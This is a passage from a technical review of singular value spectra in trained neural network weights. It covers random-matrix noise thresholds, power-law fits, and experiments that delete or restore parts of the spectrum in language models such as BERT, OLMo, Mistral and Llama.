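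Finding out where a layer's inputs lie usually requires running data through the network, because most layers have nonlinear functions between them and their singular vectors align only weakly. A layer's strongest outputs lie along its top left singular vectors, and some theories of deep linear networks assume that these line up with the next layer's right singular vectors from the start of training. Yunis found no such initial alignment in larger networks. Weak alignment among the top directions appeared soon afterwards and then became more diffuse. The clearest exception was between the query and key matrices of a transformer, which have no nonlinear function between them.

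### Changing the directions and keeping the values

The clearest way to separate singular values from singular vectors is to change one and keep the other. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, did so for attention heads, the units that decide how much one token draws on another. A head combines its query and key weights into a single matrix, and its score for a pair of tokens r and s is

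score = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …

A term is large only if both tokens have a large component along the matching pair of singular vectors. A feature here is a direction that represents some property of a token. In a toy model, Franco and colleagues trained a head to respond when one feature appeared in one token and a second feature in the other. The trained matrix had one large singular value, whose singular vectors pointed along the two features. Franco and colleagues also proved that when features are correlated, the singular vectors point along the features after a correction for the correlations, so the vectors depend on the data as well as the task.

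Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, a few terms should account for most of a head's attention to a token. The researchers used GPT-2 and a small Pythia model on sentences where the model has to supply the correct one of two names. For the Pythia heads involved in the task, one to four singular vectors were typically enough. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, which a summary based on the largest singular values would miss.

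Franco and colleagues then rotated the singular vectors at random and left the singular values unchanged. The concentration disappeared, so it had come from the directions of the singular vectors and not from the shape of the spectrum. Some heads didn't show strong concentration even before the rotation, perhaps because they respond to many features at once.

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, ran the opposite experiment on whole language models. They took OLMo 2 models that had finished general training and trained them further on specialised text, such as mathematics. The singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed. To check whether the small changes mattered, they combined the two versions of each matrix. If U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ is the matrix before the specialised training and U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ the matrix after it, the combined matrix is

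U₂ Σ₁ V₂ᵀ

The resulting matrix has the old singular values and the new singular vectors. Models with these transplanted values scored as well as the fully adapted models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The improvement therefore did not require the change in singular values, and the adaptation of these matrices lay in their singular vectors. The transplant covered only the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the other parameters, which kept their adapted values, may account for part of the improvement. The evidence comes from one family of models, all trained with AdamW. It concerns adaptation after long general training and provides little information about training from scratch, during which the spectrum changes a great deal.

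The singular vectors were also more useful for identifying which heads had learned the new material. Borodin and colleagues scored each head in several ways, then restored heads one by one, in order of score, to their state before the specialised training. If a score identifies the heads that matter, restoring from the top of the list should give a very different accuracy curve from restoring from the bottom. The table gives the area between the two curves for mathematics, where a random order gives zero.

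| Score for ranking heads | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of restoring that head alone | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| Change in singular vectors, mathematics compared with ordinary text | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| Frobenius norm of the weight change | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Fit of the original spectrum to a power law | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The score based only on the original singular values did little better than chance. Measuring the change in the singular vectors or the overall size of the weight change worked much better, and in the larger model the two worked about equally well. These scores indicate only how much the head matters for the task, not what it learned.

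Singular values still matter, despite the transplant result. Borodin and colleagues also randomly reassigned a trained model's singular values among its singular vectors, so that a direction with a large value might receive a small one. The model's quality fell almost to zero. When they reassigned only the values in the bulk, quality hardly fell, which fits the low overlap that Staats and colleagues found there.

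Fully reassigning the singular values among the singular vectors doesn't change the sorted list of values. Each matrix therefore has the same operator norm, Frobenius norm, stable rank and entropy effective rank in the working model and the ruined one, and plots of the full spectrum are identical. Telling the models apart requires knowing the singular vectors, the inputs that reach each layer and how later layers use its outputs.

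## Plotting the whole spectrum and reading it

A plot of all the singular values keeps everything about them that the norms and rank measures discard, but it doesn't show which directions they belong to. Calculating the values takes little compute. Choosing which matrix to decompose and working out what the spectrum of a random matrix of the same size would look like take more judgement.

### Choosing the matrix and computing its singular values

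Unlike a fully connected layer, an attention layer has no single obvious weight matrix, because software usually stores the weights of all its heads side by side. In the 1B OLMo 2 model, the query weights of one layer form a 2048 by 2048 matrix, made of sixteen 2048 by 128 blocks, one per head. Borodin and colleagues decompose each block separately. The spectrum of the joined matrix differs from the sixteen block spectra pooled together, because directions that several heads share reinforce one another.

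A convolution's weights form a four-dimensional array, which must be reshaped into a matrix before its singular values can be computed. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, use the largest dimension for the rows and flatten the other three into the columns. A layer with 150 filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels in 300 channels, becomes a 300 by 3750 matrix. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary but found that similar reshapings gave the same qualitative results. The reshaped matrix describes what the layer does to one patch of an image. Because patches overlap, its largest singular value can be smaller than the operator norm of the whole convolution.

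The matrix of interest is sometimes a product of two weight matrices, such as the combined query and key weights of a head. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes a single random matrix and does not apply to a product. The largest singular value of a product of two independent copies of D is about 2.6, so a reader who expected the singular values to stop at 2 would mistake noise for outliers.

Computing the singular values without the vectors takes about 4n²(m − n/3) operations for an m × n matrix with m ≥ n. That is about 23 billion for the joined OLMo matrix and 2 billion for its sixteen blocks together, so either takes a few seconds at most on an ordinary computer. A common shortcut computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW and takes their square roots. Squaring loses half the digits, and in 32-bit arithmetic it makes any singular value below roughly 1/4000 of the largest unreliable.

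### Drawing the random-matrix curve

Dividing the singular values by s√m, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the longer dimension, makes matrices of different sizes comparable. The singular values of a random matrix then run from 1 − √q to 1 + √q, where q is the shorter dimension divided by the longer. This range is 0 to 2 for a square matrix and 0.75 to 1.25 for one OLMo head.

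For a trained matrix, s is unknown. The standard deviation of all the entries overestimates it, because it includes whatever the network has learned. Suppose the 999 small singular values of B came from random noise instead of being equal. This estimate would put the edge at 2, the same as for D. But the noise accounts for only 600 of the squared Frobenius norm of 1000, so its true edge is 2 × √0.6 ≈ 1.55, and an outlier at 1.8 would go unnoticed.

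Borodin and colleagues correct for this with a recipe from Martin and Mahoney:

1. Shuffle the entries of W, which destroys any structure, and measure their standard deviation s.
2. Use s to predict the edge of the random range.
3. Subtract the squares of all the singular values beyond that edge from the squared Frobenius norm.
4. Recompute s, and then the edge, from what is left.

For the noisy version of B, the third step removes 400 and the fourth gives 1.55. If new values now lie beyond the lower edge, the last two steps can be repeated.

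Another approach uses the median, which a few large values hardly affect. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer dimension divided by the shorter. The divisor is the midpoint of the predicted range of squared values. The formula works well for a long, thin matrix such as a single head, where the median is close to the midpoint. In a square random matrix, most squared values are near zero, and the median is about 0.65 while the midpoint is 2. The formula would then give about a third of the true variance, and an edge based on it would be too low. The paper calls its threshold approximate, because trained weights aren't Gaussian and may have heavy tails.

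*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* compares two more careful methods. Bulk eigenvalue matching fits the law to only the middle values. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve, sums the curves into a smooth density and fits the law to that. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the first method found 226 outliers among the first layer's 1024 singular values, and the second found 260. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found 51 and 47.

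The paper also raises the edge slightly to allow for the random variation of the largest value in a finite matrix. For D, this moves the edge from 2 to about 2.003. A 1% error in the noise estimate s moves the edge by 0.02, so the accuracy of s matters far more than this correction.

### A histogram, a sorted plot and a plot over time

A histogram counts the singular values in each interval. It is the natural plot for checking a bulk against the Marchenko–Pastur curve, but it shows outliers poorly, since one value among a thousand makes a bar too short to see. Large outliers also squeeze the other values into a few bars. If the axis runs to 20 in steps of 0.4, D's whole quarter circle fits into five bars. Overlaid distributions are useful for comparing training methods. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) plots them for the query, key and value matrices of a 500-million-parameter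 language model. Muon's distributions were consistently more regular than AdamW's, which the paper attributes to Muon's implicit constraint on the singular values.

A sorted plot shows the singular values from largest to smallest on a logarithmic vertical axis. Every value gets its own point, so outliers, gaps and tiny values are all visible. A is a level line at 1. B is one point at 20 followed by a level line at 0.775. A cluster of nearly equal values in a trained matrix also forms a nearly level stretch. C has only three points if its other values are exactly zero, because a logarithmic axis cannot show zero. In practice, rounding errors replace the zeros with values around a millionth of the largest, so the plot drops steeply after the third point. D declines gently from 2, then drops steeply over the last few dozen values. A histogram is better for recognising a particular distribution,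 such as the quarter circle.

The third kind of plot shows the spectrum over training, with one line for each singular value or one thin histogram for each saved copy of the model. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it to separate changes in the shape of the spectrum from changes in the weights. They divided each list of singular values by its sum, which removes overall growth, and measured how much the result changed from one step to the next. In GPT-2 Small, this change peaked at about 0.01 and fell to about 0.0001 after roughly 1000 steps. Over the same period, the loss dropped from about 10 to about 4, then improved slowly. The same pattern appeared in three larger models, with up to 2 billion parameters, and under both AdamW and Muon.

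Zhang and colleagues also compared the spectrum and the weights at each step with their final versions. The cosine similarity of the spectra was nearly 1 early in training, while the weights were still far from their final values. This comparison favours the spectra, because two sorted lists of positive numbers usually have a fairly high cosine. The spectra of A and D have a cosine of 0.85, although one matrix is a rotation and the other is pure noise. The step-by-step changes are therefore better evidence.

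They propose that the spectrum settles early because the weights keep growing while the updates stay bounded, so each update changes the spectrum's shape less and less, in proportion to the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer whose weight norms always increase, an assumption that weight decay can break.

### When a planted direction shows

We can check what a plot can detect by adding a known signal to the random matrix D. The signal is t·uvᵀ, a rank-one matrix of strength t like the single-example update considered earlier, where u and v are unit vectors chosen independently of D. D sends v to a vector of length about 1, nearly perpendicular to u, so adding the signal raises the gain on v from about 1 to about √(1 + t²).

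Whether the spectrum shows the addition depends on t. Suppose that the new matrix has a singular value σ above D's range, with left singular vector a and right singular vector b. By definition

Db + t(v·b)u = σa and Dᵀa + t(u·a)v = σb

Since u and v have nothing to do with D's own singular vectors, solving these equations for u·a and v·b leaves a single condition on σ:

the average of σ/(σ² − σᵢ²) over D's singular values σᵢ equals 1/t

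The average is largest, at 1, when σ is at the edge of the bulk, and it falls as σ moves away. If t is less than 1, then 1/t is greater than 1, so no σ outside the bulk satisfies the condition. If t is greater than 1, the solution is σ = t + 1/t.

| Strength t | Gain on v | Largest singular value | Squared cosine between v and the top singular vector | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 31.62 |
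| 0.5 | 1.12 | 2 | 0 | 31.63 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 | 31.64 |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 31.66 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 31.76 |

At t = 1 the layer's output for v is 41% longer than before, but the spectrum looks the same as for pure noise. At t = 3 an outlier is clearly visible at 3.33, while the Frobenius norm has risen by only 0.4%. The outlier is larger than both the planted strength and the gain on v because the top singular vector tilts away from v towards inputs that D happens to amplify in the direction of u.

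These figures hold exactly only for infinitely large matrices, but they are accurate at modest sizes. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* planted signals of strength 3 and 2 in 100 by 200 random matrices. The average squared cosines were 0.940 and 0.859, compared with predictions of 0.939 and 0.860.

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the threshold is s(mn)^(1/4). A thin matrix therefore has a lower threshold than a square one with the same noise and the same longer side, which is a reason to plot attention heads one at a time. In the OLMo example, with s = 1/√2048, the threshold is 0.5 for a single head and 1 for the joined matrix. A signal of strength 0.8 in one head produces an outlier at 1.34 in that head's spectrum, where the bulk ends at 1.25, but no visible outlier in the joined spectrum.

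Learned signals, unlike planted ones, depend on the random starting weights, because the network computes its gradients through those weights. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) works out where the outliers appear when this dependence is included. In very wide networks, the theory leaves the bulk unchanged and predicts the outliers' paths over training. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, as the theory describes, a few singular values left a stable bulk and followed nearly the same paths at widths from 256 to 2048.

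This pattern did not hold on larger tasks. In a network trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the bulk shifted towards zero and grew a tail on the right. The spectra of six-layer language models trained on four billion tokens changed even more, and a fixed bulk with a few outliers no longer described them. Lauditi and colleagues suspect the number of outputs is responsible. Training on ten classes changes the weights in a few directions, while training on a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can change them in as many directions as the layer has. The bulk also changed shape in a simplified linear network with many outputs, though they analysed only one training step.

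### Outliers that disappear again

An outlier can emerge during training and later vanish. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, study a linear model that learns a single planted direction from noisy examples. Half of the input directions vary strongly and the other half a tenth as much. The model learns a hundred times faster along the strong directions and picks up the planted signal there early. Along the weak directions it slowly fits the noise in the examples, which takes large weights because those inputs are so small. These weights widen the bulk until it covers the outlier.

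Depending on the strength of the signal, the outlier never appears, appears and stays, or appears only temporarily. Coeurdoux and colleagues found these three cases numerically but haven't proved that there are no others. For simplicity, they track the eigenvalues of W + Wᵀ instead of singular values. The temporary case doesn't occur when all input directions vary equally. When it does occur, the overlap between the top eigenvector and the planted direction peaks while the outlier is visible, so there is a best moment to stop training.

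They also trained two nonlinear models on the same data. In a two-layer network, both weight matrices developed an outlier aligned with the planted direction at the same time, and both outliers later returned to the bulk. In a small attention model, only the value matrix behaved this way. The key matrix also had outliers, but they were perpendicular to the planted direction. An outlier is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what its designers wanted. A network may also have learned something during training even if its final spectrum has no outliers, and only a plot of the spectrum over time would show this.

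### What people have read into trained spectra

Martin and Mahoney describe a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal and sort spectra into "5+1 phases of training" by how strong the signal looks. The "+1" is a pathological case.

| Phase | What the plot shows |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur curve fits everything |
| Bleeding-out | A small shelf of values just beyond the edge |
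| Bulk+Spikes | A random bulk and a few values far beyond it |
| Bulk-decay | Much more mass beyond the edge, and a bulk that fits poorly |
| Heavy-Tailed | No clear edge, and a long tail that a power law fits better |
| Rank-collapse | A large spike at zero |

Martin and Mahoney place a matrix on this scale using the MP soft rank, the squared edge of the bulk divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is 1 for D and 0.36 after adding a signal of strength 3. If no bulk fits, they set it to zero. They warn that a good fit in the first phase means only that any signal is too weak to see, not that W is random. The planted example shows this for t up to 1.

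LeNet5, a small image classifier from 1998, was in the Bulk+Spikes phase. AlexNet, Inception and nearly all the other large models Martin and Mahoney examined had heavy tails. When they reduced the batch size (the number of examples averaged for each update) from 500 to 2 in a small version of AlexNet, the spectra of its fully connected layers moved through the phases from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose. They conjectured from these results that all large, well-trained networks have heavy-tailed weights.

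Thamm and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that trained weights are mostly random, from a set of networks that also included AlexNet. They looked at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, neighbours repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, a gap of size g has density

(πg/2) exp(−πg²/4)

The gaps in trained layers matched this formula. AlexNet's first fully connected layer failed a statistical test at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about one such failure. A second test checked whether the entries of each singular vector look like independent normal numbers, as they do in a random matrix. Only the vectors for the largest singular values clearly failed, except in a small convolutional layer, where those for the smallest values failed too.

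The two results are compatible. The rescaling removes the overall shape of the spectrum, which is what Martin and Mahoney describe, so a heavy-tailed spectrum can pass the test. The test is also easy to pass, because many kinds of matrix produce these gaps, and adding a little noise to a structured matrix can be enough. A pass therefore doesn't show that the bulk carries no information. Staats and colleagues later found that even the singular vectors with the smallest singular values in language models overlap with real input directions, which is a reason for caution.

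Borodin and colleagues trained the 1B OLMo 2 model from scratch in separate runs on 20 billion, 100 billion and 400 billion tokens, and also examined the OLMo team's own copy, trained on 4 trillion. At 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads' query matrices had a bulk with the beginnings of a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens on, they had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law fits. The 7B, 13B and 32B models had similar peaks.

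The spectra of the feed-forward matrices kept a nearly power-law tail at every training length, although the fit worsened as the models improved. Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary for better performance but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weak, because all their models had such tails and they had none without one for comparison.

They also coloured each singular value by how far its left singular vector moved during later training on specialised text. The vectors that moved most belonged to the values in the narrow peaks. Singular vectors whose values lie close together rotate easily, often without much effect on what the layer does, which could explain at least part of this movement. The peaks might also hold the directions that a model uses to adapt.

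The operator norm and the Frobenius norm were both highest in the run of around 100 billion tokens, and some layers had a much lower effective rank in runs of that length or longer. Each length was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the results don't track one model through training. With only four lengths, the true peak could lie anywhere between 20 and 400 billion tokens.

### How far to trust a power-law fit

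A power law says that the density of values above some cutoff falls like x^(−α). Papers usually fit it to squared singular values. A tail with exponent α in the squares has exponent 2α − 1 in the singular values themselves, so a 3 in one paper can be a 5 in another. The standard estimate takes the k values above the cutoff c and computes

α = 1 + k / (ln(x₁/c) + … + ln(x_k/c))

This formula returns an exponent for any list of values, whether or not they follow a power law. Applied to the squared singular values of D above 1, it gives about 2.5. *SETOL* reports that 80–90% of layers in large, well-trained networks have exponents between 2 and 6, so a purely random matrix can have an exponent in the usual range for a trained one.

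A test of the fit would catch this mistake. The fitted law puts about 12% of D's tail above 4, where D has no values. The largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance) is about 0.16, which is far too large to be due to chance with the 390 or so values in D's tail. With 50 values, about as many as a single attention head might provide, the same gap would be close to the smallest the test can detect.

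Even when a power-law fit passes its test, other distributions may also fit the spectrum. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compared power-law, log-normal and exponential fits on the spectra of query, key and value matrices. It cites earlier statistical work showing that no test can reliably tell a power law from a log-normal distribution without an exceptionally large sample. It therefore relies on the comparison with the exponential, which the power law fitted significantly better than for some matrices. That result shows that the tail is heavy but gives little evidence about its exact form. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that a power law with an exponential cutoff can describe weight spectra more informatively than a pure power law.

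Thamm and colleagues tested whether the tail has a single exponent by estimating its slope at each point with the Hill estimator. A true power law would have the same slope over a long stretch. They found no such stretch in three of the four networks they plotted. In the fourth, VGG19, the exponent was about 1 for intermediate values and about 2 for the largest. They regard a fitted exponent as a rough way to compare spectra, not as a property of the tail.

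The fitted exponents also depend on the size of the matrix. Researchers have tested the fits on random matrices whose entries follow a heavy-tailed distribution with a known exponent. *SETOL* reports that once the entries' tails are light enough, the fitted exponent levels off at a value that depends on the matrix's proportions. Any fitted exponent above 6 is uninformative because too little of the tail is left to measure. Martin and Mahoney also find it hard to infer the true exponent from the fitted one. It is therefore safer to compare exponents between layers of the same shape, fitted in the same way, than to interpret any one of them.

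### When a plot is needed

A rising operator norm with a steady Frobenius norm is a good reason to plot the whole spectrum. One singular value may have risen above the bulk, as in the example with t = 3, or a dozen may have risen together while weight decay shrank the rest. The two norms can't distinguish these cases, but a sorted plot of the singular values can.

Plotting the spectrum also shows the values near zero, which most summaries hide. The 100 smallest singular values of D contribute less than 0.1% of its squared Frobenius norm. If they all fell to zero, the operator norm wouldn't change and the Frobenius norm would drop by about 0.04%, but the layer would no longer respond to 100 input directions. The condition number would become infinite, but it would also do so if only one value fell to zero.

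Averages mislead when the singular values form several clusters. A matrix with 500 singular values of 1.41 and 500 of zero has the same Frobenius norm as D and the same participation ratio, 500. This matrix maps half of its input directions to zero and scales the other half by 1.41, whereas D has a smooth range of gains. The peaks in the OLMo attention heads are a real example of clustering.

Finally, two layers may have the same summaries and still behave differently, as B and C do, and a plot separates those two immediately.

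## What happens when parts of the spectrum are removed

A plot of the singular values shows how large each one is, but not whether the network's performance depends on it. To find out, researchers remove part of the spectrum and test the network again.

### How a removal experiment works

The procedure takes three steps:

1. Decompose the weight matrix into UΣVᵀ.
2. Set the chosen singular values to zero and leave the others, and all the singular vectors, as they were.
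3. Multiply the factors back together, put the new matrix into the network and repeat the original test, usually without further training.

Removing σᵢ deletes the vector σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ from the layer's output for an input x. Over many real inputs, the average squared length of the deleted part is proportional to eᵢσᵢ², where eᵢ is the share of the input energy along vᵢ. A direction with a singular value of 0.5 and 25% of the input energy contributes 0.0625 to the squared output, while one with a singular value of 2 and 0.1% of the energy contributes 0.004. The result of a removal experiment depends on the inputs and on how later layers use the deleted part, which cannot be measured from a single matrix.

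Removing the same number of singular values from the top and bottom of the spectrum makes comparisons difficult, because removing the top values changes the matrix far more. In a random square matrix such as D, the largest tenth of the singular values accounts for 31% of the squared Frobenius norm, and the smallest tenth accounts for less than 0.1%.

Damage from deleting singular values also doesn't prove that training stored anything in the deleted directions. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory*, consider a network with one random weight matrix frozen during training. The other layers learn to work with it, so deleting its small and middle singular values hurts the network badly, even though the matrix has learned nothing. By contrast, they found that matrices with robust learned features tolerated such deletions well.

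Removing parts of the spectrum from many layers at once adds another complication, because each change alters the inputs to later layers. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) measured this effect by replacing whole transformer blocks with linear maps fitted to their behaviour. Replacing the last block of the language model Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 1.7. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, as the quality of the linear fit (R²) fell from 0.94 to 0.60.

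The same study suggests that energy is a poor measure of importance. In GPT-2, eight of the 768 directions held about 95% of the variance in the vectors passing between blocks. Keeping only those eight in the middle blocks raised perplexity from 47 to 3441. Keeping 256 directions, with about 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145. The study is small, with one researcher and 16 text samples for evaluation, but the effects are very large.

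### Removing a tenth of the values at a time

Staats and colleagues ran their main test on BERT, fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) to answer yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The intact model averaged 73.6% accuracy over five runs. Deleting one singular value from a whole transformer had a negligible effect, so they sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups and deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type, such as all the query matrices.

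Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values reduced accuracy the most for all six types of matrix. In the feed-forward matrices that expand each vector, deleting the smallest tenth also reduced accuracy sharply, and by more than deleting the tenths in between. These are the matrices in which some singular values lie below the Marchenko–Pastur range and their singular vectors overlap with the directions of the real inputs.

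Removing the smallest singular values of a weight matrix can leave both norms almost unchanged. BERT's expanding matrices have 3072 rows and 768 columns. In a random matrix of that shape, the smallest tenth of the singular values account for about 3% of the squared Frobenius norm, so deleting them would lower the Frobenius norm by less than 2% and leave the operator norm unchanged.

Staats and colleagues also checked whether the weights alone could predict where deletions would hurt. They tested whether each singular vector's entries were normally distributed, using the same kind of test as Thamm and colleagues, and averaged the results over 15 neighbouring vectors. In the expanding matrices, the vectors for the smallest values failed the test, which matched the damage from deleting those values. The corresponding vectors in the key matrices also failed, though less clearly, yet deleting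 the small values there barely affected accuracy on BoolQ. The same deletion did hurt accuracy on a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Finding no damage on one task therefore doesn't show that the deleted values are unimportant for others.

Some earlier studies found small singular values essential, while others found that models improved without them. Staats and colleagues attribute the conflict to whether the values were removed before or after fine-tuning. When they deleted the smallest tenth from all of BERT's matrices except the embeddings and then fine-tuned the model, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but it fell significantly when they fine-tuned first. In a later paper, they report that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

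They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small values. They also speculate, but did not test, that deleting these values could undo a model's alignment, meaning the training that makes it follow its developers' intentions. But fine-tuning after the deletion gives the network a chance to repair the damage, which could produce the same difference even if fine-tuning spread its changes across the whole spectrum.

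Small singular values also matter in the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. Cancedda, in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, traced attention sinks to the directions with the smallest singular values of these matrices. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention from other tokens without being relevant to them.

### Keeping the top half

In the four networks that Yunis and colleagues trained, the large singular values mattered much more than the small ones. At each point in training, they deleted either the top or the bottom half of the singular values of every matrix except the final layer. Without the bottom half, all four networks performed almost as well as they did intact.

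The size of the singular values alone may explain much of this. Even in a random square matrix, the top half of the values accounts for 89% of the squared Frobenius norm. The result is also compatible with the BERT result, because Yunis and colleagues deleted a different portion of the spectrum from different networks and didn't fine-tune them on a new task. Staats and colleagues also found that deleting larger portions of the seemingly random part of the spectrum did significant harm.

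Magnitude pruning, a common way to shrink networks, sets the smallest individual weights to zero. It favours the same directions even though it doesn't involve computing a singular value decomposition. Yunis and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on small photographs and noted which weights were largest at the end. They then returned the network to its state at epoch 4 of 164, set all but those weights to zero for good, and trained it again.

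Magnitude pruning preserved the top singular vectors of the trained matrices, but it preserved fewer of them as pruning became heavier, and it preserved them less well in later layers. The retrained network's top singular vectors also evolved in a loosely similar way to the original network's, while its bottom ones showed no similarity. As a control, Yunis and colleagues removed the same number of weights from each layer at random. This preserved the top singular vectors much less well, and the heavily pruned network failed to learn further even though nearly all of its training remained.

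### Removing the outliers from Mistral-7B

Deleting the largest singular values damages a model, but the amount of damage doesn't show where the boundary between noise and learned structure lies. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* tries to locate that boundary with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The researchers counted the singular values above the range the law predicts for a random matrix in the attention matrices of eleven language models, then deleted those values in one model and the values below the threshold in others.

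The table shows some of the models' scores on two multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and in MMLU it answers exam questions in many subjects. Random guessing scores about 0.25 on both.

| Model and matrices | Singular values deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all attention matrices | all 112,458 above the threshold | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 |
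| Llama-2-7B, all attention matrices | 186,273 chosen at random below it | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 |
| Llama-3-8B, output matrices only | 47,676 chosen at random below it | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 |
| Llama-3-8B, value matrices only | 7,013 chosen at random below it | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 |

In the last three rows, the number of deleted values equals the number above the threshold in the same matrices. The paper concludes that the outliers contain a dominant part of what the model has learned, and that the values below the threshold matter less but are not pure noise.

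The comparison between the first two rows is weaker because the researchers deleted the outliers only in Mistral and the lower values only in the Llama models. Matching the number of deleted values doesn't make the deletions equal in size either. In Mistral, the outliers accounted for between 44% and 88% of the squared Frobenius norm, depending on the type of matrix, while the randomly selected values in Llama-2 accounted for roughly 7–11%.

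### Testing the threshold on a random matrix

Query matrices in Llama-2-7B have an average of 1519 outliers among their 4096 singular values, which is suspiciously high. A random matrix of that size should have practically none, and training usually produces only a few.

The likely cause is the paper's median-based noise estimate, which is too low for square matrices. With γ again the longer dimension divided by the shorter, the Marchenko–Pastur edge that goes with this estimate is

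threshold for σ² = (1 + √γ)² × median(σ²) / (1 + γ)

For a square matrix, γ is 1 and the threshold is twice the median. D's median squared value is 0.65, so its threshold is 1.31, which corresponds to a singular value of 1.14, below the true edge at 2. Since D's singular values follow a quarter circle, 31% of them lie above 1.14, and these account for 72% of the squared Frobenius norm.

By this formula, a purely random 4096 by 4096 matrix would have about 1290 outliers, compared with the 1519 in Llama-2's query matrices. The published counts fit this calculation well. In every square attention matrix the paper reports on, across all eleven models, 33% to 39% of the values are outliers on average, slightly more than the 31% for pure noise. These outliers account for 79% to 94% of the squared Frobenius norm, compared with 72% for pure noise.

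The paper finds an average of 261 outliers among the 768 singular values of BERT's attention-output matrices. Staats and colleagues compared the same type of matrix directly with the random-matrix curve and found that it stays close to the curve, with only a few outliers.

The Mistral experiment therefore compares the largest third of the singular values with a sample of the rest, not signal with noise. Deleting the largest 31% of a random matrix's singular values would reduce its RMS gain from 1 to 0.53. This could ruin any network that relied on the matrix, as in the example with the frozen random weights. The collapse shows that Mistral needs its largest singular values, as expected, but it is not evidence that the threshold marks where learning begins.

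### The value matrices of Llama 3

In the last row of the table, deleting 7,013 values below the threshold reduced MMLU to chance. This looks like the opposite result, but those values are more than a fifth of all the singular values in these matrices. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which four query heads share each key and value head, so its value matrices are 1024 by 4096 and have 32,768 singular values across the 32 layers.

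The shape also keeps values below the threshold well above zero. Scaled like D, the singular values of a 1024 by 4096 random matrix lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so deleting one always removes a direction with substantial gain. The values deleted from Llama 3's value matrices accounted for about 15% of the squared Frobenius norm, compared with about 8% for the far more numerous values deleted from its output matrices.

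Twice the energy doesn't obviously explain a loss more than seven times as large on MMLU. The model still seems to have worked to some extent, since HellaSwag fell only to 0.649 and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, only from 0.812 to 0.779. The test format may explain the difference. MMLU is usually scored by the letter the model prefers, while the other two compare complete answers, so damage to how the model picks a letter could by itself lower the MMLU score. The researchers made one random selection of values and recommend repeating the test with several.

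The shape of the matrices also largely explains another of the paper's findings, that value matrices have far fewer outliers under grouped-query attention. The average number of outliers falls from 1392 in Llama-2-7B to 219 in Llama-3-8B. The threshold gives about 1290 and 140 outliers for random matrices of the two shapes, so most of the fall would occur without any difference in what the models had learned.

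### Undoing part of the training

Researchers can restore part of a matrix to an earlier state instead of deleting it. This tests what a particular stage of training contributed while keeping what the model had learned before. Borodin and colleagues, for example, restored attention heads in OLMo 2 models to their state before specialised training in mathematics.

Restoring any single head changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, and for some heads accuracy improved. The order in which Borodin and colleagues restored the heads mattered more when they restored many. The power-law fit was little better than chance at ranking the heads, but a score comparing two kinds of further training was more useful. To compute it, they measured the Frobenius norm of each head's weight change after training on mathematics, rescaled these norms to run from 0 to 1 across the heads, and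 subtracted the rescaled norms for training on ordinary text. Heads with a low score had changed no more for mathematics than for ordinary text.

Restoring the 15% of heads with the lowest scores in the 7B model raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 4%, and restoring up to 60% caused no significant loss of accuracy. The outcome depended heavily on the earlier general training. In a 1B model that had seen only 20 billion tokens, accuracy fell quickly with every score tested. In the released 32B model, restoring every head still improved accuracy, so the useful part of that model's adaptation must lie elsewhere, most likely in the feed-forward matrices.

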